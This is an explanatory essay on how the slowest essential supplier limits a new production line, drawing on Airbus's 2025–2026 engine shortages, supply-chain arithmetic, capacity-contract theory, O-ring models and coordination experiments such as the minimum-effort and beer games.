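# When the slowest supplier limits a new production line

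## How a production line depends on its suppliers

At the end of June 2025 Airbus, the European aircraft maker, had 60 new A320-family jets that were "fully produced but with engines missing", as its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, put it in Airbus' *Q2 FY2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The industry calls such aircraft gliders. Three months earlier there had been 17, according to Aviation News Online. Airbus could not deliver the gliders, so the money it had spent building them stayed tied up. Thomas Toepfer, the finance chief, said they were the main reason the company's free cash flow for the half-year was minus €1.6 billion.

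A factory that assembles bought-in parts cannot for long produce finished goods faster than its slowest essential supplier delivers. This is nearly obvious for a single month, since an airliner cannot be finished without engines. Growth is harder because when a company opens a new line or speeds up an old one, its suppliers and their own suppliers must expand too, and any of them may be late.

The same problem applies to some forecasts about artificial intelligence, in which robots build factories that make more robots at a growing pace. Those forecasts assume that the thousands of industries supplying a robot factory can all expand together. Most evidence on this question comes from aircraft, cars and other ordinary products.

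### The chain behind the assembler

The assembler is the company that puts the final product together, such as Airbus, Boeing or Ford. A supplier's tier is its distance from the assembler: tier 1 sells to the assembler, tier 2 sells to tier 1, and so on. IATA and Oliver Wyman's *Reviving the Commercial Aircraft Supply Chain* (2025), a study by the airlines' trade association and a consultancy, sorts the aircraft industry into four tiers. Tier 1 includes engine makers such as CFM and Pratt & Whitney and builders of large structures such as Spirit AeroSystems. Tier 2 makes components and subassemblies, tier 3 includes makers of detailed parts such as SKF, and tier 4 supplies raw metal, castings and forgings. Actual purchases don't always follow this order. A foundry that sells directly to an engine maker is tier 2 by distance, but the study puts all castings in tier 4.

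Aircraft assemblers used to depend less on other firms. According to IATA and Oliver Wyman, Boeing and Douglas made their own structures, major systems and interiors in the 1960s and 1970s, with tens of thousands of workers near the final assembly lines. In the 1990s Bombardier and Embraer began to hand engineering work and financial risk to tier 1 partners, and the rest of the industry followed. Suppliers then bought one another, and the ten largest tier 2 makers of aircraft structures went from 17% of that tier's revenue in 2007 to 44% in 2023. For many components, the aircraft's original specification names a single source, so the assembler can't buy them elsewhere when that supplier is late.

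The manufacturer may also not know where a delay started. Part of the 2025 engine shortage began inside CFM, a joint venture of GE and Safran. GE delivered engine cores late, which held up Safran, and then Safran's workers went on strike for seven or eight weeks. Further down the supply chain, according to Argus Media, Pratt & Whitney's parent company RTX has to divide a limited supply of forgings and castings between spare parts and new engines. IATA and Oliver Wyman recommend that the industry map its entire supply chain to find hidden bottlenecks, which suggests that few firms have such a map.

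A part's price is a poor guide to how much production a shortage of it can delay. Engines make up about 25% of the value of a new airliner and landing gear about 3%, but an aircraft needs both. In 2025, a shortage of toilets delayed Airbus's long-haul A350. "You can't really build an airplane without a toilet," said Christian Scherer, the head of its commercial aircraft business, as quoted in International Business Times' *Airbus First-half Profit Climbs 85% To $1.7 Bn* (2025).

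### Rate, ramp and the time it takes to grow

The rate of a line is the number of finished products it makes per month. Monthly deliveries vary much more than the rate does. Faury recalled a December in which Airbus delivered about 137 aircraft, and said it had not been producing at that pace. The ramp is the period in which a line or a supplier increases its output from the first units to the planned rate. The word can also mean a planned increase on a line that already runs. Airbus (2026) aims to build between 70 and 75 A320-family jets a month by the end of 2027. In the first half of 2026 it delivered 271, or about 45 a month. That figure probably understates the present rate, because Airbus deliveries bunch towards the end of the year, but the planned increase is still steep, and every supplier of an essential part has to match it.

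How quickly a supplier can respond to rising demand depends on its lead time and its expansion lag, which are easy to confuse. Lead time is the time from placing an order to receiving the part. Expansion lag is the time from a supplier's decision to add capacity to the first added output that customers may use. A foundry might ship a casting eight weeks after the order and still need three years to double its output, because it has to buy furnaces, train people and get the new process approved. An assembler that knows only the lead time will plan to increase production faster than the foundry can supply castings.

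That approval is called qualification, the set of tests a part, process or supplier must pass before anyone may use its output. In aircraft, it can take longer than everything else combined. IATA and Oliver Wyman put the design and certification cycle for landing gear at five to eight years, and they found no new Western tier 1 landing gear supplier in more than two decades. An assembler halfway through a ramp therefore cannot simply switch to a new supplier. Even where a second qualified supplier exists, it may have no spare capacity. The A320 is the only major single-aisle jet in production with a choice of engine, yet FlightGlobal (2026) reported that when Pratt & Whitney could not deliver enough engines, CFM would not promise Airbus any extra for 2026.

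A buffer is stock or spare capacity that a company holds so that a late delivery does not stop the line. Buffers work well for short delays but poorly when a shortfall lasts. If a line needs 60 sets of a part each month and receives 55, a stock of 20 sets covers the gap for four months, and after that the line runs at 55. Gliders, aircraft built without their engines, are an expensive buffer. Building them kept Airbus's halls busy and meant aircraft were ready when the engines came, but in the meantime Airbus could not collect the cash due on them.

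### Why a new line is more exposed than a running one

When a production line has run for years, the assembler has had time to find its weak suppliers. Either they improved, the assembler replaced them, or it learned to keep an extra month of their parts in stock. On a new line, the assembler has not had time to do this. Stocks are also thin, because parts go into products almost as soon as they arrive and there has been no slow period in which to build up a reserve. Airbus counters this by buying ahead. Toepfer told analysts in 2025 that the company's inventories would keep rising until production had settled at a stable level.

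Designs also keep changing early on. If an engineer moves a bracket, a month's stock of the old bracket may become scrap, and the new one may have to be qualified before a mechanic can fit it. A supplier that was on schedule last week can then be behind through no fault of its own.

The largest difference during a ramp is that the assembler and all its suppliers are increasing production at once. On a settled line, when one supplier has a bad month, the others are running normally, and the assembler can send its engineers to help the one in trouble. In a ramp, each supplier is adding machines and hiring while waiting for its own suppliers to do the same. Ramp coupling is this dependence of one firm's ramp on the ramps of all its essential suppliers, and of their suppliers in turn. A company can do everything right and still miss its planned production rate because a firm it has never dealt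 with delivers a furnace a year late.

Increasing production can add to the competition for parts, because each new jet that enters service will need spares and repairs that draw on the same factories as new engines. Faury said in 2025 that the engine makers were struggling to serve both airlines and aircraft makers, as the fleet of new-generation A320s grew quickly and its engines needed more spare parts than expected.

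### Finding the binding constraint

A production line faces many limits, but usually only one holds back output at any moment. Relaxing this binding constraint would raise output at once, while relaxing any other limit would not. People in the aircraft industry call it the "pacing item". In October 2026, according to CAPA's *Airbus CEO reports no cancellations or postponement requests for aircraft deliveries*, Faury called the supply chain "much better" than in earlier years and said that Pratt & Whitney's engines still set the pace of the ramp. Both statements can be true because better supplies of everything else do not increase the supply of engines.

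By this definition, one can test whether an input limits the line by supplying more of it and seeing whether output rises. Faury suggested that engines were the limit when he said that Airbus would prepare to deliver more aircraft in 2027 if it received more engines, or a firm promise of them. Outsiders can rarely run this test, so they have to look at what piles up and where.

Products that are complete except for one part suggest that a supplier is limiting the line. The 60 gliders are a very clear example. But suppliers can still be the limit when there are no such products. The German aviation site aero.de reported in *Airbus will 2027 keine A320neo-"Glider" bauen* (2026) that engines would remain the limiting factor in 2027, but that Airbus would park no gliders because it now starts only as many aircraft as it expects to have engines for. The shortage is then visible, if at all, as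 empty slots on the assembly line rather than as parked aircraft. Cabin parts need a further check because airlines usually order their own seats and galleys, and under those contracts the airline is responsible for on-time delivery. A jet that lacks only its seats may be waiting for a firm that the assembler did not choose.

Parts piling up at a station suggest that the assembler's own line is causing the delay. If the wings and engines have arrived and the aircraft is still late, more deliveries from suppliers would only lengthen the queue. In the spring of 2026, Airbus warned A350 customers of delays caused by bottlenecks in its own component plants, as aero.de reported in *Airbus kann Liefertermine für A321neo nicht einhalten* (2026). The same article blamed the supply chain for expected delays to the A321neo, the longest member of the A320 family, so the two programmes were apparently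 running late for different reasons.

Whether a parts shortage counts as a supplier problem depends partly on who owns the plant that makes the parts. In 2025 Airbus named Spirit AeroSystems as a source of pressure on its plan to increase A350 production. Airbus has since taken over some of Spirit's work, so a shortage of the same parts would now count as Airbus's own problem.

Unsold finished goods suggest that demand is limiting output. This is easy to rule out for Airbus, which had orders for 9,222 commercial aircraft at the end of June 2026, more than ten years of work at the roughly 870 deliveries it planned for that year. Its order book is better evidence of demand than the number of finished aircraft parked outside, because a parked aircraft may already have a buyer. Faury mentioned jets that customers had accepted but that were still waiting for a missing document or financing.

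A regulator can limit a production line by capping its output, and the US Federal Aviation Administration set such a cap for Boeing's 737 MAX in 2024. A published cap is easy to identify, but it restricts output only if the line and its suppliers could produce more. If output stays well below the cap, something else is limiting it.

Some cases don't clearly fit any of these signs. Airbus delivered no A330neos in June or July 2026 and only one in August, according to The Straits Times' *Airbus finds quality issues on A330neo jet, slowing output* (2026), after it found quality lapses in the horizontal tail plane and had to inspect aircraft during production. A missing part would look the same in the delivery figures, but Airbus instead lacked assurance that the part was sound. Finding what limits output in such a case means tracing the fault to a design, a supplier's workshop or the assembler's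 own.

The supplier that limits production can also change. In the summer of 2025, Faury told analysts that engines were holding back the year's deliveries, not staff or Airbus's own production system. CFM had caught up with its engine schedule by November, but Airbus still had to cut its delivery target for the year from about 820 aircraft to 790 because of faulty metal panels, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus lowers delivery guidance due to panel issues* (2025).

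### Why companies' own explanations need checking

Most public evidence about production limits comes from the companies concerned, which have reasons to blame their suppliers. Doing so reassures shareholders that management has done its job, and it may support a claim for money. Reuters reporter Tim Hepher wrote in March 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Airbus was pursuing possible damages from Pratt & Whitney over late engines. From then on, Airbus's explanation for its lagging output was also part of its side of a dispute.

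Faury complained that Pratt & Whitney was putting repairs for airlines ahead of engines for new A320s (AIN, 2026). Pratt's top commercial executive told The Air Current (2026) that the company's main concern was the hundreds of aircraft already grounded while they waited for engine inspections. Pratt also said that slow repairs had left fewer engines for new aircraft (Hepher and Loeve, 2026). Both companies accept that there is a shortage, but they disagree about whether Pratt owed Airbus a larger share of what it could make. This disagreement makes no difference to Airbus's output in a given month, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, because a manager can change who gets the next engine fairly quickly, while increasing the total number of engines may have to wait out an expansion lag.

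On the 2025 call, Ken Herbert, an analyst at the bank RBC, pointed out that A320 output came to only the low 50s a month even with the gliders counted, well below the production rates Airbus had been citing. The published figures of 232 deliveries and 60 gliders over six months give a slightly lower rate, just under 49 a month. Faury replied that Airbus had produced exactly what it had planned at the end of the previous year. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the gap, because a plan can already allow for a slow supplier or a slow line, and meeting it doesn't show which of the two limited output.

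Critics of the manufacturers also have interests at stake. IATA and Oliver Wyman say one root cause of the industry's delays is a business model in which manufacturers look to repairs and spare parts for much of their profit. IATA represents the airlines that pay for those repairs. An explanation deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interests, as Airbus's admission about the A330neo tail did, or when someone outside the dispute can check it by counting parked aircraft.

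## Why the slowest supplier sets the pace: the arithmetic and the incentives

An airliner needs two engines and one set of landing gear. Suppose that in one month an assembler receives 120 engines, 55 sets of landing gear and 64 fuselages. It has enough engines for 60 aircraft, enough landing gear for 55 and enough fuselages for 64, so it can finish 55. The general rule is:

*output = the smallest value, across all parts, of (deliveries of that part ÷ number each product needs)*

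Economists call this assumption fixed proportions, or Leontief production, after Wassily Leontief. It holds when one input cannot replace another, as spare engines cannot replace missing wheels. Agronomists apply the same rule to crops, whose growth depends on the scarcest nutrient.

In this example, another 20 engines would add no aircraft. Another 20 sets of landing gear would add only five, because engines would then become the limit. The value of an extra part depends on the supply of the other parts, so a supplier deciding whether to expand has to guess what the others will do.

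*Supplier bottleneck and information dissemination* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2023) describes how production of Bing Dwen Dwen dolls, the mascot of the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, could go no faster than one silicone company could make the clear shell around each doll. Aircraft and cars have far more parts than a doll, and large numbers of parts cause delays even when every supplier is good.

### Complete sets of parts

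Suppose a product has 1,000 different parts, and each is on time 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 parts arrive on time is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In another 37% of cases, exactly one part is missing. To have complete sets 95% of the time, the assembler needs each part to be on time about 99.995% of the time, which means roughly one late delivery in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000.

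Over a year, the line may still lose little output rather than fall to 37% of the plan, because a late part usually arrives some days later. The assembler can move the product down the line and fit the part out of sequence, which the industry calls travelled work. This takes extra space and labour, and mechanics make more mistakes. But if a supplier delivers too few of a part month after month, no later delivery makes up the gap.

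The 37% also assumes that parts are late independently of one another. If the same 1,000 parts come from 50 suppliers, each sending its 20 parts in one shipment that is either on time or late, the chance of a complete set rises to 95%, though no supplier has become more reliable. Stock also helps. If only one late delivery in 20 is more than a week late, an assembler with a week's stock of every part runs out of a given part only 0.005% of the time and has complete sets on about 95% of days. It has to hold that stock for all 1,000 parts, since it doesn't know which will be late.

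### The slowest of fifty ramps

Suppose that 50 suppliers must all reach a new rate before the assembler can. Their times are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of three months, so about two-thirds of them finish between month 9 and month 15. On average, the slowest of the 50 takes about 2.25 standard deviations longer than the mean, so the last supplier finishes at 12 + 2.25 × 3, or about 19 months.

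If an assembler promises the new rate for month 12 because the average supplier needs 12 months, the chance that all 50 suppliers will be ready by then is about one in a quadrillion. Even at month 18, when each supplier has a 98% chance of being ready, the chance that all 50 are ready is 32%.

Even eliminating the slowest supplier's delay entirely would bring the date forward by little more than a month, because the second-slowest supplier finishes at about 17.6 months on average. Making all the suppliers more predictable helps more. If the standard deviation falls from three months to one and a half, the last supplier finishes at about 15.4 months, although the average supplier is no faster.

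The normal distribution probably understates how late the last supplier will be, because a supplier can easily be a year late but can hardly be a year early. If the average and standard deviation stay the same but each ramp takes nine months plus an exponentially distributed delay, which is usually short and occasionally very long, the last supplier finishes at about 22.5 months.

Suppliers' delays also tend to have common causes, such as a shortage of titanium or welders. If the ramp times of any two suppliers have a correlation of 0.5, the last supplier finishes at about 17 months on average instead of 19. If all the delays were identical, the average would be 12. But correlation also makes the finishing date harder to predict. At a correlation of 0.5, its standard deviation rises from about 1.4 months to 2.3. These figures also assume that the average ramp stays at 12 months, and a real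 titanium shortage would lengthen it.

A buffer can bring the date forward. If the assembler holds enough of every part to run at the new rate for the last three months of each supplier's ramp, it reaches that rate at about 16 months. But while a supplier is still ramping, it can build up stock only by making more than the line uses, so either the supplier starts earlier or the line runs slower for a time.

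### When each tier waits for the one above

Suppliers in different tiers add a further delay if they expand one after another. Suppose four suppliers, one in each tier from the top down, need 6, 12, 18 and 24 months to expand. If each waits for the firm above it to finish, the whole expansion takes 60 months, compared with 24 if all four start on the day the assembler announces its plan. Suppliers still have a reason to wait. A component maker in the third tier has no use for more castings until its new machines are running, so it doesn't order more until then, and a fourth-tier foundry that looks only at its order book sees no reason to grow before month 36.

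| Supplier | Expansion lag | Each waits for the one above | Plan takes 3 months to pass down each tier | All start together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 6 months | months 0–6 | months 0–6 | months 0–6 |
| Tier 2 | 12 months | months 6–18 | months 3–15 | months 0–12 |
| Tier 3 | 18 months | months 18–36 | months 6–24 | months 0–18 |
| Tier 4 | 24 months | months 36–60 | months 9–33 | months 0–24 |

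Better information can therefore reduce the total delay from the sum of the tiers' lags to the longest single lag, but no further. However early and clearly the assembler shares its plans, the tier 4 supplier still needs 24 months, and only a change in how that supplier expands, such as quicker furnace delivery or qualification, will shorten the total. Better information also changes which lags are worth shortening. Cutting tier 1's lag from six months to one saves five months when the tiers wait for one another, but nothing when they start together.

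Some waiting is unavoidable because one firm needs another's new output to finish its own work. If the tier 1 supplier needs three months to qualify its product with castings from the new furnaces, the total is 27 months even though everyone started at once.

### Why a supplier may hold back

If suppliers all start expanding at the same time, a foundry has to order furnaces long before anyone orders the extra castings. Its managers have to believe the assembler's plan and also that the other suppliers will carry it out, because castings for 70 aircraft a month are worth no more than castings for 60 if another supplier can make parts for only 60.

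Li and colleagues model this choice with several suppliers that make different parts of one product. Each decides how much capacity to build, and the lowest capacity limits everyone's sales. For an experiment, they set the cost of a unit of capacity at 80, whether or not it is used, and the revenue from selling its output at 100. The supplier gains 20 on an extra unit if the output sells and loses 80 if it doesn't, so the unit is worth building only if the chance of a sale is above 80%.

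Suppose demand is certain and each of the other suppliers has a 95% chance of reaching the new rate. With four other suppliers, the chance that all of them reach it is 81%, and expanding barely makes money on average. With five, the chance falls to 77%, and expanding loses money on average. The other suppliers are making the same calculation, so a supplier that suspects them of holding back has one more reason to hold back itself.

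Li and colleagues show that the number of suppliers would make no difference if they were all fully rational and had the same information. They could all build for 60 a month because each expected the others to, or all build for 40 for the same reason, since no supplier gains by building for 60 alone. The number matters once suppliers interpret the buyer's forecast differently, because each then sees the others' capacities as partly random. The lowest of many random numbers tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, so each supplier cuts its own capacity to match. In a laboratory experiment, students playing the suppliers built less when there were three of them than when there were two.

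The same researchers also interviewed six retailers in the home appliance trade, and five believed that more suppliers meant worse bottlenecks. This is weak support because the sample is small and the arithmetic of complete sets would make bottlenecks worse with more suppliers even if none of them held back.

### Forecasts that suppliers do not believe

A supplier may build too little capacity even when no other supplier limits output. Suppose each finished product earns the assembler and its supplier a combined 100 after production costs, a unit of monthly capacity costs 20, and monthly demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 40 to 80. The two firms' combined expected profit is highest at a capacity of 72 a month, where the last unit has a 20% chance of being used. If the supplier receives 40 of the 100, its own expected profit is highest at 60 a month, where that chance is 50%. It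 builds less because it pays the full cost of capacity but receives only 40% of the earnings from using it.

The assembler wants the other 12 units and pays nothing for idle machines, so it has a reason to announce a high forecast whatever it expects. Cachon and Lariviere (2001), in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, analyse this problem for a manufacturer and the only supplier of a critical component. The supplier knows that the manufacturer gains by exaggerating, so it may disbelieve even an honest forecast, which leaves both worse off.

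The proposed remedy is for the manufacturer to make a promise that would be expensive if it were lying about its forecast. A firm commitment to buy at least 50 units a month does this, because it costs almost nothing to a manufacturer that expects to need 70 and a good deal to one that expects to need 40. A flat fee paid in advance is a poor signal because it costs the same whether or not the forecast is honest. The drawback of a purchase commitment is that even an honest manufacturer may face lower demand than it expected and have to pay for parts it cannot use.

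Paying a supplier to reserve capacity can also fail. If the manufacturer cannot inspect the supplier's furnaces and staffing closely enough to prove how much capacity the supplier has built, the supplier can take a fee for 72 units, build 60, and be caught only in months when demand exceeds 60. In Cachon and Lariviere's analysis, such a supplier decides how much capacity to build based only on what it earns for the parts it delivers.

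Tomlin (2003), in *Capacity Investments in Supply Chains*, therefore focuses on the price. He shows that a manufacturer often does best with a quantity premium, the reverse of a bulk discount, so that the average price per part rises with the size of the order. In the example above, if the supplier earns 40 on each of the first 60 units and 80 on each one after that, it builds 70 instead of 60, and the assembler still keeps 20 on every extra unit sold. Tomlin extends the result to products assembled from many suppliers' parts. He also disputes part of the earlier analysis. Using a more detailed account of what suppliers can get away with, he finds that firm commitments and options raise a supplier's capacity even when both sides know the demand forecast, so they are useful for more than making the forecast believable.

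Shortages give buyers another reason to exaggerate. Suppose two customers each need 60 parts, and the supplier can make 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90 instead, it gets the 60 it needs and the other gets 40. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, show that many ways of rationing encourage this over-ordering, while others lead buyers to order exactly what they need. Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, notes that shortages often occur where capacity is expensive and slow to add, or when a new product comes out. Both conditions hold for a new aircraft or car. If orders double during a shortage, the supplier has reason to suspect that many of them will disappear once it ends.

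*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers 3,031 orders that one of the largest chip makers placed with 78 equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The chip maker gave its suppliers forecasts two years ahead or more as soft orders, which it could change or cancel. It usually placed the firm order only three to six months before delivery. A machine took longer than that to build, so to deliver on time, a supplier had to start while the order was still soft.

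Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm, and suppliers responded by waiting. For each month the chip maker moved an order's delivery date, the supplier took about a quarter of a month longer to deliver after the firm order came. Suppliers that had suffered more cancellations also delivered more slowly. Cancellations did more harm when the industry had more orders than it could ship. The chip maker retaliated by cancelling more often with suppliers that had been late.

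The pattern fits distrust on both sides, though it doesn't show how many of the cancelled orders were placed dishonestly. The period extended into the 2001 slump, when a chip maker had good reasons to change its mind. This buyer was also unusually powerful and bought each type of machine from a single supplier.

Li and colleagues argue that exaggeration can sometimes help suppliers. If all of them are building too little because each fears the others will too, an inflated forecast leads them all to build more, and each can sell more of what it makes. But their model covers a single round of decisions, and their experiment reshuffled the groups so that no buyer could gain a reputation. The chip equipment suppliers, by contrast, remembered the buyer's past cancellations. An assembler may be able to use an inflated forecast to persuade its suppliers to expand for one ramp, but if the orders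 do not come, they will trust its forecast less in the next.

This also limits how much better information can help the tiers in the table. *Competition and Cooperation in a Two-Stage Supply Chain with Demand Forecasts* finds that when a supplier and a retailer each have their own forecast, there is little point in sharing them unless the two firms' incentives are aligned, and sharing can even leave the pair worse off. In Goncalves's simulations, retailers that were slower to notice a supplier's delays made the system more stable because they were slower to inflate their orders.

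Aircraft suppliers have had doubts of this kind. In 2024, Aviation Week and McKinsey's *Survey* of 175 industry leaders found what McKinsey's Henry Marcil called "general skepticism across the supply chain" about the planned rates. Four-fifths of suppliers said they were not ready. *MAX Suppliers Expect Rate 38 In 2026* (Bruno) reported late that year that suppliers to the Boeing 737 MAX expected to reach 38 sets of parts a month by early 2026, at least half a year after Boeing's target. A supplier that plans for the later date helps cause the delay. However, the surveys can't distinguish suppliers that doubt the target from those that can't meet it, because a supplier short of welders will also expect the target to slip.

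More recent answers are mixed. Roland Berger's *The global aerospace supply chain in 2026*, a survey of European suppliers, found that more than 70% felt well or very well prepared for the coming ramp, but it still listed production capacity among the problems. McKinsey's *Is commercial aerospace ready for a demand reckoning?* (2026) reported that 94% of respondents expected the shortage of aircraft and engines to last at least another year. It also reported that forecasters now expected air traffic to grow by 2.1% in 2026, less than half their January projection. A foundry that needs two years to expand has to weigh both the shortage and the slower growth, because its new furnaces will serve the market of 2028 or 2029.

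Bain, another consultancy, wrote in 2026 that most long-term agreements in aerospace run for more years without committing the buyer to the firm volumes a supplier needs before it invests. Consultancies sell advice on such agreements, but Bain's claim is consistent with the theory, in which a long contract with no minimum order does nothing to show that the buyer's forecast is honest.

### O-ring theory

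Doubts about other people's reliability can also discourage investment in quality. The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his account of this after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A product requires *n* tasks. Each worker has a quality *q*, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. Expected output is

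*E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B*

where *k* is capital, *α* measures how much capital matters, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. The qualities multiply, just as the chances of on-time delivery do in the arithmetic of complete sets. Two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one at the same task.

This is a milder assumption than the minimum rule, under which improving anything except the scarcest input does not increase output. If the worst task has a quality of 0.5, raising it to 0.6 increases output by 20%, but raising another task from 0.9 to 1 also increases output, by 11%.

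Kremer then halves the quality of two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%. The return to doing any other task better also falls by 75%, so people doing the other tasks invest less in their skills, and output falls further. His model is about workers and countries, but the multiplication works the same way for suppliers. A firm earns the least from spending on reliability when its product goes into a machine that another supplier's part will delay anyway.

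If everyone can see how skilled each worker is, the best workers end up together and invest the right amount in their skills. When skill is hard to observe, workers invest too little, and if the effect is strong enough, an economy can settle at either a high or a low level of skill. The lower tiers of a supply chain look more like the case where skill is hard to observe, since few assemblers know which suppliers are in those tiers.

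A firm can avoid depending on an unreliable supplier by making the input itself. Kremer's example is McDonald's in Russia, which arranged its own beef production because it could not buy beef of the quality it needed and was not allowed to import it. He adds that this gives the firm a longer production chain of its own and makes it vulnerable to a breakdown anywhere along that chain.

Kremer supports the theory with ten broad facts, including that rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft. He concedes that each fact may have other causes, so together they show that the theory is plausible but don't test it against rival explanations. Economists have since built other "weak-link" models on the idea. According to *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), some recent models suggest that weak links could limit the productivity gains from AI.

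*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes an opposing effect. When a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the remaining ones and does them better. The benefit of automating a task therefore depends on which others the firm has already automated, and the firm may have to automate several together before it gains from any of them.

### What weakens the rule

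The minimum rule assumes that no input can replace any other, and allowing even a little substitution changes the result greatly. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage by which firms shift from one input towards another when their relative price changes by 1%. The minimum rule's fixed proportions mean an elasticity of zero. If a product has 1,000 equally important inputs and the supply of one halves, output also halves under that rule. With an elasticity of one half, which is still low, the standard formula gives a fall in output of about 0.1%, and the supply of that input would have to drop by 99.9% before output halved.

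Much therefore depends on whether the elasticity is zero or just small. For the finished parts of a certified aircraft, it is very close to zero over a few months. It is higher for raw materials, and for a whole economy over some years, because buyers find other sources and engineers find other designs.

Redesign can also remove the scarce part. Li and colleagues point to carmakers, including General Motors and Tesla, that set out to replace several cheap chips with a single more capable one during the chip shortage. Having fewer parts helps even when none of them is scarce. If each part is on time 99.9% of the time, a product with 500 parts has a complete set 61% of the time, compared with 37% for a product with 1,000 parts. According to Bain, GE Aerospace has worked with critical suppliers to redesign parts to make them easier to produce. It also committed more than $100 million to investment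 in its suppliers in 2026. In aircraft, a new design may need qualification before use, so redesign seldom gets a late ramp-up back on schedule.

Stock and overtime help sooner than expanding capacity does. Stock covers a short gap, and overtime at the slowest supplier can narrow a longer one. But the suppliers that take longest to expand often have the least overtime to offer, because equipment such as a furnace may already run day and night.

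## Laboratory experiments on coordination, with people and with AI agents

Unlike a survey of suppliers, a laboratory experiment can separate doubt about a plan from inability to carry it out, because the experimenter can ensure that every player can do what the plan requires. Any shortfall must then come from what the players expect of one another or from how they handle delays.

### The minimum-effort game

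In an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each player privately chose an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's return depended on the lowest choice in the group:

*payoff = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)*

Each player earns $1.30 a round if everyone chooses 7, and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. A player who expects all the others to choose 7 earns the most by also choosing 7, so the only reason to choose a lower number is doubt about what the others will choose.

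Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds without talking and learned the lowest choice after each one. From the fourth round on, every group had at least one member at 1, and by the tenth, 72% of the players had reached it. Of 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 reached 7. When partners changed every round, choices drifted with no clear trend. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of this and several similar experiments after five rounds:

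| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs explain much of this. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. Leaving aside the choices in between, 7 is the better bet only if the chance that all the others choose it is above 50%. In a pair, that chance depends on one other person. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 has to choose 7 with a probability of about 95%. The suppliers in Li and colleagues' example, whose threshold was 80%, would have to trust one another even more.

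### Restoring high effort

Van Huyck and his co-authors then made effort free for the same large groups. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 84% of players chose 7 in the first round without the cost, and 96% did by the fifth. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% of players dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. This may be partly because 96% is still too low for a large group. If each of 15 players independently chooses 7 with that probability, all of them do so only 54% of the time, so the players may never have seen the whole group succeed.

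Communication helps small groups coordinate, but Weber cites experiments in which large groups still had difficulty even when they could talk. He also cites studies in which different incentives improved coordination among seven or eight players.

His own method was to start small. Two students played the game for several rounds, then others joined on a schedule known to everyone, until there were 12. When the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, several groups stayed coordinated above the lowest effort, some of them at 7. When the newcomers had not seen the record, every group ended up with a lowest choice of 1, as did the groups that started with 12. An aircraft assembler needs all its suppliers from the start, but it could perhaps raise the production rate in small steps and show each supplier that the others had met the previous step.

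### The beer game

The beer game, a teaching exercise from MIT, includes delays, which the minimum-effort game does not. Its players form a supply chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player ships what it can and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out, and only the retailer sees what customers want. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar.

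In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed games played by students and executives. Customers bought four cases of beer a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 to the end. Players could not discuss their plans, but everyone on a team shared the goal of minimising its total cost. Each supplier had only one customer, so nobody could get a larger share of scarce beer by exaggerating an order.

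Orders still grew at each stage. Weekly customer demand rose by four cases, while the factory's weekly orders rose by 28, to an average peak of 32 around week 20. This growth in swings from stage to stage is called the bullwhip effect. The beer arrived after the need had passed, and players who had been short of stock had far too much. Teams spent $2,028 on average. A simple ordering rule, using only the information players had, would have cost $204. Better rules may exist, so teams may have overspent by even more. Sterman discarded 37 of his 48 games because of bookkeeping errors, which were slightly more common in the games with the largest swings.

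Sterman's explanation is that players overlooked beer they had already ordered. On average, they took account of only about a third of it when placing the next order. He compares this to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. One factory player completely ignored beer on order, raised orders to 50 cases a week and ended up with 69 cases in stock and hardly any orders to fill. Another counted everything on order, and its orders varied less than those it received, although its customer was more erratic than the first factory's. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they drew a steep rise and a collapse.

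Later experiments suggest that the effect can be reduced but is hard to remove. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that it persisted when every player knew the range and likelihood of customer orders. They also found that sharing stock levels reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts this finding in a plan to repeat their experiment with AI models. Fu and Gonzalez (2006) found that players improved significantly with practice. Managers of a new production line get little practice of this kind, because a ramp takes years.

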